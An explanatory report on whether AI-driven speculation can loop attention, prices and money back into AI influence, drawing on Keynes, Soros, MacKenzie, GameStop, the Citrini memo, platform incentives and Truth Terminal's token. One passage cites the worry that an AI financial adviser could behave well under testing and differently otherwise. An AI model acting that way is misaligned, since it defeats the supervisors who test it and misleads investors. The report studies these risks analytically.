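# Whether AI-driven speculation can capture attention and financial markets and entrench its own influence

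## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Speculation is buying or selling an asset mainly to profit from a change in its price. For most of the history of markets, people did both the speculating and the talking that drew others in. Software now does some of both. Language models (AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and that answer and act through text) write posts about shares and crypto tokens. AI agents (systems that take actions such as posting or trading with some independence from a human) place orders. Investors also bet heavily on the companies that build these systems.

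One hypothesis is that AI-driven speculation forms a feedback loop, a chain of effects that returns to its starting point and strengthens or weakens the first change. The proposed loop has five links. AI output attracts attention. Some of the people who notice it trade, and their trades move prices. A price rise leaves somebody with more resources, and if they spend those resources on computing, better models or a larger trading account, the result is more AI output. The strong version of the hypothesis adds that the loop ends in entrenchment, meaning influence that is hard to reverse and persists after the profit or attention that created it has gone.

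### Three kinds of speculation

The phrase "AI-driven speculation" covers at least three activities, and they put money in different pockets.

Speculation by AI systems means that software decides what to buy and sell. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies, including 80 in which a language-model system made actual trading decisions that were then tested, mostly on historical data or in simulation. Only 47 of the 80 reported explicit transaction costs, so some of the profits in this literature exist only on paper. Any real profits belong to the owner of the account. The system gains only in the loose sense that a satisfied owner may give it more money to trade with.

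AI systems can promote speculation without trading software, because people may buy an asset after reading a chatbot's posts about it. The best-known case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot whose posts helped to popularise a crypto token in 2024. Anyone who held the asset before others bought it can gain, including the chatbot's owner and strangers. The idea that the system itself gains also makes most sense here, because a program can hold the keys to a crypto wallet and spend from it, though usually with a human closely involved.

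Speculation on AI companies is the ordinary kind, in which investors buy shares because they expect other investors to pay more for them later. It does not require AI systems to post online or trade. The gains go first to the AI industry's shareholders and then to its firms, which can raise money on better terms.

Evidence about one of these activities is of little use in judging the others. A tenfold rise in a chipmaker's shares would not show that chatbots can move markets. Even if a chatbot did move the price of a joke token, trading software might still not earn enough to pay for its own expansion.

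### Value, price and price impact

An asset's fundamental value is its worth based on the income investors can expect from it. If a share will pay 5 a year forever, and investors could earn 5 per cent elsewhere at the same risk, its fundamental value is 100. A memecoin is a crypto token that promises no income and whose price depends on attention to a joke or story, so its fundamental value is roughly zero by this definition, whatever it sells for. AI companies fall between these cases because they have income, but most of the income investors are paying for is years away. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that people know very little about what a business will earn ten years ahead. A high price for an AI company therefore does not by itself prove that there is a bubble.

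An asset's price can differ from its fundamental value even when everyone acts sensibly. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, Keynes argued that it is foolish to pay 25 for an investment you believe is worth 30 if you expect the market to price it at 20 in three months. Someone who meant to hold it "for keeps" could ignore the expected market price, but most professionals cannot, because they have to answer for their results long before the income arrives.

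Price impact is how far an order moves the price against the trader who places it. Suppose sellers are offering 100 shares at 10.00, another 100 at 10.05 and another 100 at 10.10. Someone who buys all 300 pays 10.05 on average, and the next buyer faces a price above 10.10. Textbook finance models often leave this out. In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, MacKenzie (2006) lists among their usual assumptions that traders can buy and sell at prevailing prices without affecting them.

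The feedback hypothesis depends on price impact, since without it no amount of AI trading would move a price. But price impact is also a cost to the trader. The buyer of the 300 shares has pushed the price up while buying and will push it down again while selling, so moving the price is usually not enough to make a profit. Somebody else has to buy at the higher price. Attention is one way to find such a buyer, which is why the hypothesis links attention and trading.

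### Where the idea comes from

None of the reasoning behind the loop is new, and most of it predates modern AI.

In a 1971 essay, excerpted at length in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), the economist Herbert Simon argued that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce. Most of the burden of information therefore falls on the reader. The attention economy, meaning the competition for people's limited attention and the businesses that earn money from it, depends on this scarcity.

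Simon's point supports the feedback hypothesis by explaining why attention is worth capturing, but it also implies that a flood of AI posts cannot raise total attention by much. A language model makes a post almost free to write but adds no hours to the reader's day, so promoters can gain attention mostly by taking it from one another. Simon allowed that an information system can reduce the demand on attention if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". An AI agent that reads the posts and then trades for its owner would do this, and it would remove human attention from the chain entirely.

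Keynes's comparison of professional investment to a newspaper competition links attention to prices. In the competition, readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average choice. A contestant who wants to win sets aside her own taste and tries to predict what the others will pick, knowing that they are also trying to predict each other's picks. Keynes wrote that investors are likewise "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". A promoter, human or artificial, therefore only has to convince readers that other readers will buy an asset, not that the asset is valuable.

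Keynes did not think that speculators playing the guessing game always dominate the market. He wrote that it makes a vast difference whether investors who look to long-term income outweigh them. He then listed the handicaps of the long-term investor, who needs more money in reserve, should borrow less, and faces harsh criticism from committees while the crowd is still making money. He also described how share prices affect investment in a business. A company whose shares stand very high can issue new ones on favourable terms, which has the same effect as borrowing cheaply. Speculators who care nothing for a business can therefore determine how much of it gets built.

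George Soros, the hedge fund manager, used the term reflexivity for the idea that beliefs about a market change the market they describe. In *General Theory of Reflexivity* (2009), he argued that people try to understand their situation and, at the same time, to change it to their advantage. The truth of "this is a revolutionary moment" depends partly on how many people the statement stirs, whereas "it is raining" is true or false whatever anyone thinks. Negative feedback brings beliefs and reality closer together, while positive feedback drives them apart. Soros held that positive feedback cannot do this forever because the gap eventually becomes too wide to overlook.

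Soros's standard example is the late-1960s boom in conglomerates, companies that grew by buying unrelated companies. Suppose a conglomerate has 100 shares and earns 100 a year, or 1 per share, and enthusiastic investors pay 30 for each share. It buys a dull company that also earns 100 a year but sells for only 1,000, paying with about 33 new shares. The combined firm now earns 200 on 133 shares, or 1.50 per share. Neither business has improved, but earnings per share have risen by half, which looks like the growth investors expected. If they keep paying thirty times earnings, the share price rises to 45, and the next purchase is easier still. In the actual boom, the conglomerates' results eventually could not keep up with expectations, the price trend turned, and earnings collapsed. Soros, in *Financial Markets* (2009), drew the general conclusion that prices can alter the fundamentals they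 are supposed to reflect.

In the same lecture, Soros conceded that negative feedback can stop the process at any time and that most price errors are more like waves sloshing in a swimming pool than a tidal wave. He also cannot use his model to predict whether a boom will survive a given setback. He mistook the emerging-market crisis of 1997–98 for the turning point of a much longer credit boom, which came ten years later.

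Telling a forecaster about reflexivity does not clearly improve its forecasts. Park (2026), in *Reflexivity as Prompt*, gave three language models disguised data on American share prices from two boom-and-bust periods and asked them, for each of 144 months, which way the market would move next. When the models could see 60 months of history, adding company earnings and a full account of reflexivity raised GPT-5's accuracy from 52.8 to 59.0 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 56.2 to 52.8 per cent. With 36 months of history, the same additions lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 54.9 to 50.7 per cent. These differences are weak evidence, because luck alone can easily shift a score by four points over 144 forecasts. The forecasts also did not move prices, so the study tested whether knowing the theory helps a forecaster, not whether the theory is true.

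Sociologist Donald MacKenzie's study of the Black-Scholes-Merton model of option prices offers better evidence that ideas can reshape a market. (An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell an asset at a set price.) When economists published the model in 1973, it fitted actual prices only roughly. The fit then improved quickly, and by 1976–78 it was good by the standards of social science. MacKenzie argues that this was partly because traders used the model to find options that were cheap or expensive relative to each other, and their trades closed those gaps, bringing prices closer to the model.

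The formula's fit to market prices deteriorated markedly after the crash of October 1987 and did not recover. MacKenzie uses this to answer the objection that the formula was simply correct and traders took a few years to learn it, since in that case the fit would be expected to last. He admits that before-and-after comparisons of this kind cannot settle the cause. Using a model can also create the conditions that make it false, and MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, reserve that word for such cases.

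MacKenzie limits the thesis in a way that applies to the whole subject. Beliefs can move a market, but losses among people who act on mistaken ones counteract the effect. He argues that if Black and Scholes had made an algebraic slip and published a formula that gave half or double the right price, its use could not have made it true for long, because people who relied on it would have steadily lost money to people who did not.

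The most extravagant precursor of the hypothesis does not keep within that limit. The circle around the philosopher Nick Land, who led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit in Britain in the 1990s, coined the word "hyperstition" to mean, roughly, a fiction that helps to make itself real. Interviewed by Carstens (2009), in *Hyperstition*, Land called it a positive feedback circuit that includes culture as a component, and distinguished it from superstition, which is merely false. In his economic example, novelists imagined cyberspace, the idea attracted investment, and the investment built something like it. The group's own definition, which the Orphan Drift Archive reproduces from a 1995 text, also includes the claims that hyperstitions intensify coincidences and call to "the Old Ones", which there is no obvious way to test.

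Without its occult parts, hyperstition is close to Soros's reflexivity, with stories in place of forecasts. Land's account is weak evidence because it doesn't estimate how much investment the novels caused or what engineers would have built without them. Far more fictions must have attracted no money than attracted some. Land says the effect needs "favorable" circumstances whose nature requires further investigation, so most of the work remains to be done.

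### Loop gain

Loop gain, k, determines whether a feedback loop dies out or keeps growing. It is the size of the change that returns after one round of the loop, divided by the size of the first change.

Suppose that spending on AI rises by 1 million dollars for some outside reason, and that the resulting attention, trades and price rises lead to a further 500,000 dollars of spending. Then k is 0.5. If k stays the same, the next round brings 250,000, the one after that 125,000, and so on. For a first change of 1 the total is

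1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If T is this total, everything after the first term is k times the whole series, so T = 1 + kT, which gives T = 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1. The total is twice the first change when k is 0.5 and ten times the first change when k is 0.9. When k is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies because each round is at least as large as the one before. The total then grows until it reaches a limit, such as buyers running out of money or a regulator stepping in.

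A chain of several links tends to have a low k. A link's strength is the percentage change it produces divided by the percentage change it receives, so a link has strength 0.8 if a 10 per cent rise at one end produces an 8 per cent rise at the other. The loop gain, k, is the product of the link strengths. Five links of 0.8, each strong by the standards of economics, give a k of about 0.33, and the first change grows to only about 1.5 times its original size. A single weak link can make k low even when the others are strong. Some links can exceed 1, as when a small rise in attention causes a large rise in price, and a loop needs at least one such link to run away.

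The formula also gives reason to be suspicious of confident estimates, because small errors in k have large effects when k is near 1. The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 20 when k is 0.95. The value of k can also change, rising while a boom is drawing people in and falling once they have spent their savings. A loop with a high k takes many rounds to produce most of its effect. When k is 0.9, it needs 22 rounds to reach nine-tenths of the total. That might take an afternoon if each round is a burst of posts and trades, but decades if each round means building a data centre.

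### Three tests

The hypothesis has to pass three tests, and it can fail any one of them while passing the others.

Each link in the claim needs evidence that one thing causes the next, because two things can rise together for other reasons. Good news about AI, for example, can lift attention, share prices and spending on the same day without any of them causing the others. Designed experiments, natural experiments and close timing can sometimes separate cause from coincidence. The effect also has to be large enough to matter after costs.

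The links form a loop only if the money returns to where the loop began. If a stranger makes a fortune on a token that a chatbot promoted and spends it on a house, that money has left the loop. The same is true when a trading firm pays its profits to its partners. The links must also belong to the same kind of speculation. A chatbot's followers, a simulated trader's profits and a chipmaker's share price could easily be presented as an alarming loop, even if no such loop exists.

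Another test is whether the influence gained during a boom outlasts it. Loop gain can't settle this, because a loop with k above 1 can produce an enormous bubble that leaves nothing behind, while a weak loop can fund something that lasts. The fear of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence by small steps as institutions come to depend on AI, rests far more on this test than on how high any price goes. Black-Scholes is again a useful precedent. Option prices stopped matching the theory after 1987, but MacKenzie found it still embedded in how traders talked and in the technical devices their markets ran on. He points out that a model built into procedures and software can affect people who doubt it or have never heard of it.

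## How attention moves prices and what platforms gain

In the proposed loop, attention leads people to trade, and their trades move prices. Economists studied both steps long before language models existed, and their findings about human attention are the baseline for judging AI.

### Why noticing a share tends to raise its price

Investors can buy shares in any of several thousand companies, but most private investors sell only shares they already own. Suppose a post about a small company reaches 10,000 people, 50 of whom own its shares. After reading it, 200 people like the company more and decide to buy, while another 200 like it less. On average, only one of the second group has any shares to sell, so a post that divides opinion evenly still produces far more buyers than sellers. The effect shrinks as ownership spreads. If half the readers already owned shares, there would be about 100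 sellers for the 200 buyers.

Short sellers can correct some of this imbalance by borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Few private investors do this, because the lender charges a fee and the possible loss has no limit, since the price can keep rising. With a new memecoin, there is often nobody to borrow from.

The economists Brad Barber and Terrance Odean tested this reasoning in *All That Glitters*, published in 2008, using trading records from several American brokers. They looked at shares likely to have caught investors' attention by being in the news, trading unusually heavily or moving sharply the day before. Customers of one large discount broker bought the shares with the most unusually heavy trading nearly twice as often as they sold them. They did much the same with shares that had just fallen steeply, which is hard to explain as a response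 to good news. Professional money managers, who search for shares systematically and own plenty they can sell, showed no such pattern.

That study counted trades but did not measure how far they moved prices. *In Search of Attention*, a 2011 paper by Zhi Da, Joseph Engelberg and Pengjie Gao, came closer. It measured attention by Google searches for stock ticker symbols, on the theory that somebody who types in a ticker is probably thinking about the share. Among about 3,000 American companies between 2004 and 2008, an unusual rise in searches predicted that a share would outperform similar shares by a little over 0.3 per cent during the next two weeks. Almost all the gain disappeared within a year. This suggests that the searches did not simply reflect good news about the company, which should have raised the price for longer.

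A 0.3 per cent gain on a $100,000 holding is $300 before trading costs, so a promoter earns very little from ordinary attention to ordinary shares.

Concentrated attention moves prices more. In *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (2022), Barber, Odean and two co-authors studied Robinhood, a phone-based broker popular with new investors. The shares that its users bought most intensely on a given day lost an average of 4.7 per cent over the next 20 trading days, after adjusting for movements in the wider market. During the app's outages, trading fell most in the shares attracting the most attention, which is good evidence that Robinhood users were causing some of that trading. Part of the effect came from the app's design. Its list of "top movers" showed the biggest fallers alongside the biggest risers, and Robinhood users bought both, whereas other private investors leaned towards the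 risers.

Because the gain usually fades, a promoter has to sell early to keep any of it, and the late buyers pay.

### GameStop as the human baseline

GameStop, a struggling American chain of video-game shops, shows how far human attention can push a price. Its closing share price rose from $17.25 on 4 January 2021 to $347.51 on 27 January, as users of a Reddit forum urged each other to buy. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, later reported that the number of accounts trading the share in a day rose from about 10,000 at the start of the month to nearly 900,000.

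Enthusiastic buyers kept GameStop's share price up for weeks. Hedge funds that had bet heavily against the company also had to buy shares to close their bets as the price rose, which pushed it up further. The regulator's staff found that this forced buying made up a small part of total buying, although many people remember the episode as a short squeeze.

On 28 January Robinhood and several other brokers stopped customers from buying more, after the clearing house that guarantees trades demanded extra collateral. The share price fell 44 per cent that day. By 19 February it had closed at about 40 dollars, still more than twice its early January level, and it rose sharply again in March.

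GameStop also profited from the attention its promoters drew, selling new shares in April and June 2021 for nearly 1.7 billion dollars. When Keith Gill, the best-known promoter of the share, returned to social media in May 2024 after three years of silence, the price jumped again and the company raised about 3 billion dollars more within weeks. This is a fair example of influence outlasting the boom that created it, but it doesn't illustrate a closed loop well, because the company did not spend the money on more posts.

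In *Selling Abstraction*, Leah Libresco Sargeant says the prices of GameStop and the joke cryptocurrency Dogecoin reflect, at best, people's attachment to a community of traders. She quotes the columnist Matt Levine's 2021 "Elon Markets Hypothesis", the idea that assets gain value from their nearness to Elon Musk and not from the income they produce. The promoters of one crypto token acted on this idea by spending $600,000 on a sculpture of a goat with Musk's head, riding a rocket. They left it outside Tesla's headquarters, hoping he would tweet about it. He did not, and the token went to zero. Successful promotions are easy to remember, so estimates of how often promotions work should include failures like this one.

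### What AI changes

A language model makes posts cheap to produce, and it can also adapt a message to each reader and reply at any hour. But writing is only part of a promoter's work. The goat's makers had enough text, but they failed to get the attention of the one man they needed. Truth Terminal is memorable partly because few other AI promoters found a large audience.

Easily produced content might matter most when it is false news, because a false report can affect trading even if it lasts only a few minutes. Three American cases allow a rough comparison. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured the president. The Dow Jones index fell about 1 per cent and recovered within minutes. In May 2023 a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread through accounts including one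 posing as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 0.3 per cent before recovering. The third case, on 7 April 2025, did not need AI. During a market panic over tariffs, a false headline reported that the president was considering pausing them for 90 days. The S&P 500 swung from a deep loss to a gain of more than 3 per cent, then fell back after the White House denied the report.

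More sophisticated fakes did not produce larger moves, and the AI picture had the smallest effect. The 2013 message carried the authority of a real news agency, and the 2025 headline was news that frightened investors badly wanted and could easily believe. Two days after that headline, the president announced a real 90-day pause and the index rose 9.5 per cent. An investor who had ignored the denial and held on would have done very well, which suggests how hard it is to judge a rumour in real time.

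Automated accounts can also make a share look popular. *Cashtag Piggybacking*, a 2019 study by Stefano Cresci and colleagues, examined 9 million tweets about American shares and found coordinated groups of accounts mentioning obscure companies alongside famous ones, so that anyone searching for the famous company would see both. A detection program classified 71 per cent of the accounts behind the suspicious tweets as bots. The study shows that people were trying to draw attention to obscure shares on a large scale well before modern language models, but not that many investors were misled. Better models should make such accounts harder to distinguish from people, but bots have no money to invest, so the campaign still depends on human buyers or on trading software that mistakes the tweets for real demand.

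Investors also seek out advice from chatbots. In a 2025 survey by the broker eToro of 11,000 private investors in 13 countries, 19 per cent said they used AI tools such as ChatGPT to choose or adjust their investments, up from 13 per cent a year earlier. eToro sells AI features to investors, and its survey figure doesn't measure how much money they invested on that advice. Still, if the figure is even roughly right, chatbots now narrow thousands of possible shares to a handful for many people, as headlines and "top movers" lists did for the investors Barber and Odean studied.

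There is some causal evidence that the advice affects trading. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, found that trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, particularly in companies with fresh news. As in the Robinhood study, the outages are useful evidence because they have little to do with any particular company's prospects. But volume measures how much people trade, not the direction of their trades. A chatbot would reduce attention-driven buying if it told users to buy a broad index fund and leave it alone, and increase it if it gave a million people the same three exciting stocks.

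### Checking becomes the bottleneck

The economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference in August, that AI reverses an old relationship between producing information and checking it. Until recently, finding something out took much more work than checking an answer. AI produces information with almost no effort, so the volume grows rapidly. Checking any single item may still take less work than producing it honestly, but there is now far too much to check.

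Suppose an investment firm's analysts can check 50 claims a day. They can check every claim if 40 arrive, but only one in 80 if 4,000 arrive. An AI tool that makes them ten times faster raises this only to one in eight. They could keep up if they knew which claims deserved checking, but working that out also takes some checking.

In Brunnermeier's account, the deeper cause is that a system can generate content without understanding it, whereas checking content requires at least some understanding. A system can write a fake earnings report as easily as a genuine-looking one, but detecting the fake may require knowing the business. His argument adds to Herbert Simon's point about scarce attention by separating the attention needed to notice a claim from the larger amount needed to establish whether it is true. Promoters can exploit this gap because noticing a claim takes a second and is enough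 to make somebody buy.

Brunnermeier considers several remedies and finds a flaw in each. Digital signatures can prove where a document came from, which would help against an impostor posing as a news agency, but they can't prove that the document is true. The 2013 message would have passed because it came from the agency's real account. Investors could ask a panel of AI systems to check each claim, but near-copies of the same model will tend to miss the same things, so agreement among a hundred of them is little better than one model's answer. Someone would also still have to judge whether the panel deserves trust.

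He also rejects the simple analogy with drug licensing, in which a regulator tests a product once before people can buy it. Unlike a drug, an AI adviser changes with every update and might learn to behave well under test. He proposes that no company should release an AI-based financial product until the supervisor has a more capable model than the one the product uses. This rule would be very demanding, since somebody would first have to build models better than those the public can buy and give the supervisor access to them.

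Brunnermeier offers theory and examples but doesn't measure how much false information now reaches investors or how much goes unchecked. He calls the work speculative, deliberately concentrates on bad scenarios, and thinks AI's benefits for finance probably outweigh its risks. Those benefits include better fraud detection and cheap personal advice for people who could never afford a human adviser. The three false-news cases give some reason to doubt that checking has become the bottleneck for the biggest stories. A false claim that moves the whole market gives thousands of people a reason to check it, and in these cases checking took minutes. The argument is more convincing for a small company or an obscure token, where perhaps nobody will bother to check.

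### The memo from 2028

Some influential writing about markets cannot be checked because it makes no claim about the present. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment newsletter Citrini Research and the fund manager Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo dated June 2028. In the story, companies replace office workers with AI agents, profits and share prices rise sharply, and the companies spend the profits on more computing. But the former office workers spend less. Unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent, borrowers default, and the S&P 500 falls 38 per cent from its October 2026 peak. The memo uses "Ghost GDP" to mean output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy.

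The piece was introduced as "a scenario, not a prediction". Luke Kawa reported in *Software stocks crater as independent research piece details potential AI dystopian scenario* that Citrini's post linking to it had 4.5 million views on X by Monday morning. The profile of James van Geelen, Citrini's founder, was among the two most viewed on the Bloomberg terminal, the data service that professional traders use. That day the S&P 500 fell 1.0 per cent and the Dow 1.7 per cent, or 822 points. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

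The memo was only part of the reason stocks fell, because investors had many other worries. The Associated Press's report on the day's trading, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), led with the president's weekend announcement of 15 per cent tariffs on other countries and with fear of competition from AI, and does not mention the memo. That report and Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* also give more specific reasons for many of the largest falls.

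| Company | Change on 23 February | Reason in the market reports |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | −13.1% | News that Anthropic's Claude can modernise programs in COBOL, an old computer language |
| CrowdStrike (computer security) | −9.8% | A new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws |
| KKR (private equity) | −8.9% | Its stakes in software companies |
| Capital One (credit cards, banking) | −8.8% | Fear that AI will slow spending by high earners |
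| American Express | −7.2% | Fear that AI will slow spending by high earners |
| United Airlines | −5.2% | Snow and cancelled flights |

IBM accounted for roughly a quarter of the Dow's 822-point drop, because the index weights companies by share price and IBM's shares fell by almost 34 dollars. The memo may have made investors more nervous about the COBOL news, but it isn't needed to explain IBM's fall.

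The payment companies are better evidence that the memo had an effect. Neither report contains fresh news about American Express or Capital One. Both describe a fear that AI will hurt well-paid workers and so reduce their spending, which was the memo's central argument. The memo's scenario also included AI agents shopping around to avoid card fees. If American Express had moved with the S&P 500, it would have lost 1 per cent, so about 6 percentage points of its fall need another explanation. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, also appeared in the memo and was down 6.6 per cent, according to prices a reader posted during the day.

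The memo discussed many companies, and people listing the ones it hurt naturally chose those whose shares had fallen, so their lists may overstate its effect. A proper test would take every company the memo named, estimate how each one's shares would normally have moved that day, and compare the group with similar companies it left out. Even then, the named companies' shares might have fallen without the memo, because it covered companies that AI plausibly threatens, and investors had already been looking for such companies for weeks.

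The selling had started well before the memo. Fortune (2026) reported on 5 February that software shares had lost roughly 1 trillion dollars in seven trading days. On 12 February the S&P 500 fell 1.6 per cent as investors sold companies they thought AI would hurt, according to Choe (2026) in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*. That was a worse day than 23 February, and it came before the memo. Steve Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, a note for clients of Interactive Brokers, listed the groups that investors had already sold in turn: software companies, insurance brokers, wealth managers, property brokers and logistics firms. Investors might well have sold payment companies next even without the memo.

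The timing of the sell-off does not settle what caused it. Before trading opened on Monday, contracts that track the S&P 500 were down only 0.22 per cent, which Jim Edwards (2026) attributed to tariffs in *Stocks sell off as traders wake up*. Sosnick was surprised that the market then opened flat and rose briefly before the selling began. The memo had been public since Sunday and the tariff news since Saturday, so a market that absorbed information instantly would have reacted to both at the opening bell. The delay makes more sense if the memo affected prices by drawing attention, with the selling growing as more people heard about it.

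Sosnick had never heard of Citrini before that morning and had not managed to read the memo, only news articles about it. As in Keynes's newspaper competition, a trader who thinks the scenario is silly may still sell American Express if he expects others to take it seriously.

The memo probably deepened the fall in the share prices of payment and delivery companies, and perhaps of others, but it likely accounts for at most a modest part of the fall in the whole market. Nobody has published the comparison needed to estimate its effect.

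Attention lowered prices in this episode, which also complicates the simple account of its effects. Barber and Odean's imbalance applies to private investors, who own shares in only a few companies. Large funds already hold shares in nearly every big company, so they have plenty to sell when a story frightens them. Attention should therefore raise the price of an obscure share or token more reliably than that of a large company such as American Express.

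Humans wrote the memo. It shows a story about AI moving investors, with no sign that an AI system persuaded anybody. AI was involved in later coverage, however. The Daily Perspective's *A Substack Post Spooked Wall Street. That Should Worry All of Us* (2026) appeared on 1 March under the name of a declared AI persona, on a site that has since closed. It stated flatly that a blog post triggered the fall, although it mentioned IBM's separate news further down. A human journalist could have written the same thing, but the example fits Brunnermeier's worry well because producing the confident version of the story took almost no effort, while checking it means going through prices, times and rival explanations.

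Human critics had already answered the memo by then, and the AI persona's article cited one of their replies. On 26 February, three days after the sell-off, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Nick Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, had published a rebuttal based on economic data.

### When prices make the news

Sharp price changes attract attention. The fall in prices on 23 February put the memo on the front page of the *Wall Street Journal*'s website, where it must have found many new readers. If price moves regularly lead to coverage like this, attention and price changes could reinforce each other even if no profit went back into AI.

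*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) measures this link from prices back to attention in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. In the three days after a price jump of at least five percentage points, news articles on the subject cited the market's odds about a third more often than at comparable times for the same market. The difference was also positive in a comparison with similar markets that had not jumped.

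A third is a substantial effect, but only about 5 per cent of the almost 45,000 jumps came at a time when there was a relevant article that could have cited the odds. The pattern also did not appear in technology markets, perhaps because reporters cover product announcements directly and have little need for betting odds. A real event can move the odds and create demand for articles at the same time, so some of the extra citations might have appeared even if the price had not moved.

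### Who earns money from the attention

Social media companies sell advertising, so they want people to keep reading. Most rank posts by expected engagement. A model estimates how likely a user is to like, reply to or share each post. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

In 2023 Twitter, now X, published the weights it used to rank posts, which included 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like. Suppose a careful post about a company's accounts has a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 0.2 per cent chance of a reply. Likes and replies together give it a score of 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.002, or 0.047. A post announcing that the company is about to collapse has a 3 per cent chance of a like but a 2 per cent chance of an angry or excited reply. It scores 0.285, about six times as high, though fewer people like it.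 X has since changed its system, but any ranking that rewards replies gives writers a reason to provoke them.

Smitha Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking in 2023 by comparing the posts it showed several hundred users with those they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking showed them more posts that were angry or hostile to political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose. The audit did not cover financial posts, though there is no obvious reason why the ranking would treat share tips differently.

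It is less clear whether ranking systems favour AI-made content in particular. Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein studied about 120 Facebook pages that posted many AI-generated images, often without saying so, and found that Facebook was recommending such images to people who did not follow the pages. The video company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account in 2025 and judged that about a fifth of the first 500 short videos it was shown were low-quality AI productions. These findings show that ranking systems spread AI content widely, but not that they favour it, because nobody compared AI and human posts of equal appeal. The AI posts may have been recommended often simply because there were so many of them.

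Sunhao Dai and colleagues made a matched comparison in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, though for search rather than social media. They had language models rewrite human passages while keeping the meaning, then checked which version search systems ranked higher. Systems based on neural networks tended to rank the machine's version higher. If the tools that chatbots use to look things up have the same bias, AI-written claims about a company would be more likely than human promoters' claims to reach investors who ask chatbots for advice. This possibility deserves a direct test on financial questions.

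Some platforms pass part of the money on to writers. X pays eligible accounts according to the engagement their posts receive from paying subscribers, so a person running an AI account can profit from talk about a share without owning any. Human newsletter writers can do the same. Citrini's followers pay 999 dollars a year, according to the Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026). A thousand new subscribers would bring in about a million dollars, of which Substack, which hosts the newsletter, keeps a tenth. A newsletter can therefore earn more from a gripping scenario than from a sober one, whichever turns out to be right, though this does not show that Citrini wrote the memo for money.

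Brokers also benefit more from their customers' activity than from their success. Robinhood charges no commission on share trades. Instead, trading firms pay it for sending them its customers' orders, so its income rises when people trade more. In the second quarter of 2021, at the height of enthusiasm for Dogecoin, a cryptocurrency created as a joke, Robinhood earned 233 million dollars from cryptocurrency trading. Dogecoin accounted for 62 per cent of that, or about a quarter of the company's total revenue. In the next quarter, as enthusiasm faded, Robinhood's cryptocurrency income fell to 51 million dollars. Robinhood also owns Sherwood News, which published Kawa's article on the memo. Sherwood discloses the connection, and Kawa's report contains nothing improper, but the same company can earn from both the story and the trades it prompts.

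Sites that let anyone create a crypto token have the most direct interest in trading volume. Pump.fun, the best known, opened in 2024 and took a fee of about 1 per cent on trades in newly created tokens. If people trade 1 million dollars' worth of a token every day for 30 days, a 1 per cent fee brings in 300,000 dollars, even if the price ends where it began and the traders as a group have lost money. The site earns the fee whichever token succeeds and whether a human or an AI agent promotes it.

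This makes platforms the most dependable winners in the proposed feedback loop, since they earn money from every round of attention while individual promoters mostly fail. A broker can pay that money to shareholders, but several of the largest sellers of attention also build AI. Meta and Alphabet fund much of their AI development from advertising, and X belongs to SpaceX, which trains its own models. Some income from attention therefore returns to AI, but most of that income comes from advertisements for ordinary goods and would continue even if nobody on these sites mentioned stocks.

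## AI agents that promote crypto tokens

Most promoters fail while the platforms collect fees, but in late 2024 Truth Terminal seemed to complete the whole feedback loop on a small scale, though people did much of the work at every step. Its posts attracted attention, people bought a token that it had endorsed, the price rose, and the bot's crypto wallet filled with money that could pay for staff and computing.

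### From a joke to a billion-dollar token

In March 2024, Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher in New Zealand, set up two copies of the language model Claude 3 Opus to talk to each other. With some goading from Ayrey, they produced a mock religion based on an obscene internet picture from the 1990s. He then trained Meta's Llama model on transcripts of his own conversations with Claude and gave the resulting bot an account on X. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) dates the bot's first post to 17 June 2024.

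In July the bot asked the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen for money in a conversation on X. Squiffs reports in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that the request included $10,000–15,000 for adjustments to the model and $20,000–30,000 as a reserve. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin as a grant. The bot had also suggested launching a token that only people who engaged with it enough could buy, and users began posting at it in the hope of qualifying, three months before there was a token to buy.

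On 10 October the bot posted that it would keep writing about "Goatseus Maximus" until it had manifested it into existence. Someone else spent less than $2 creating a token with that name (GOAT) on Pump.fun, and an anonymous account sent the bot a link. This is about as close as real events come to hyperstition, a fiction that makes itself real, although the only real result was a token.

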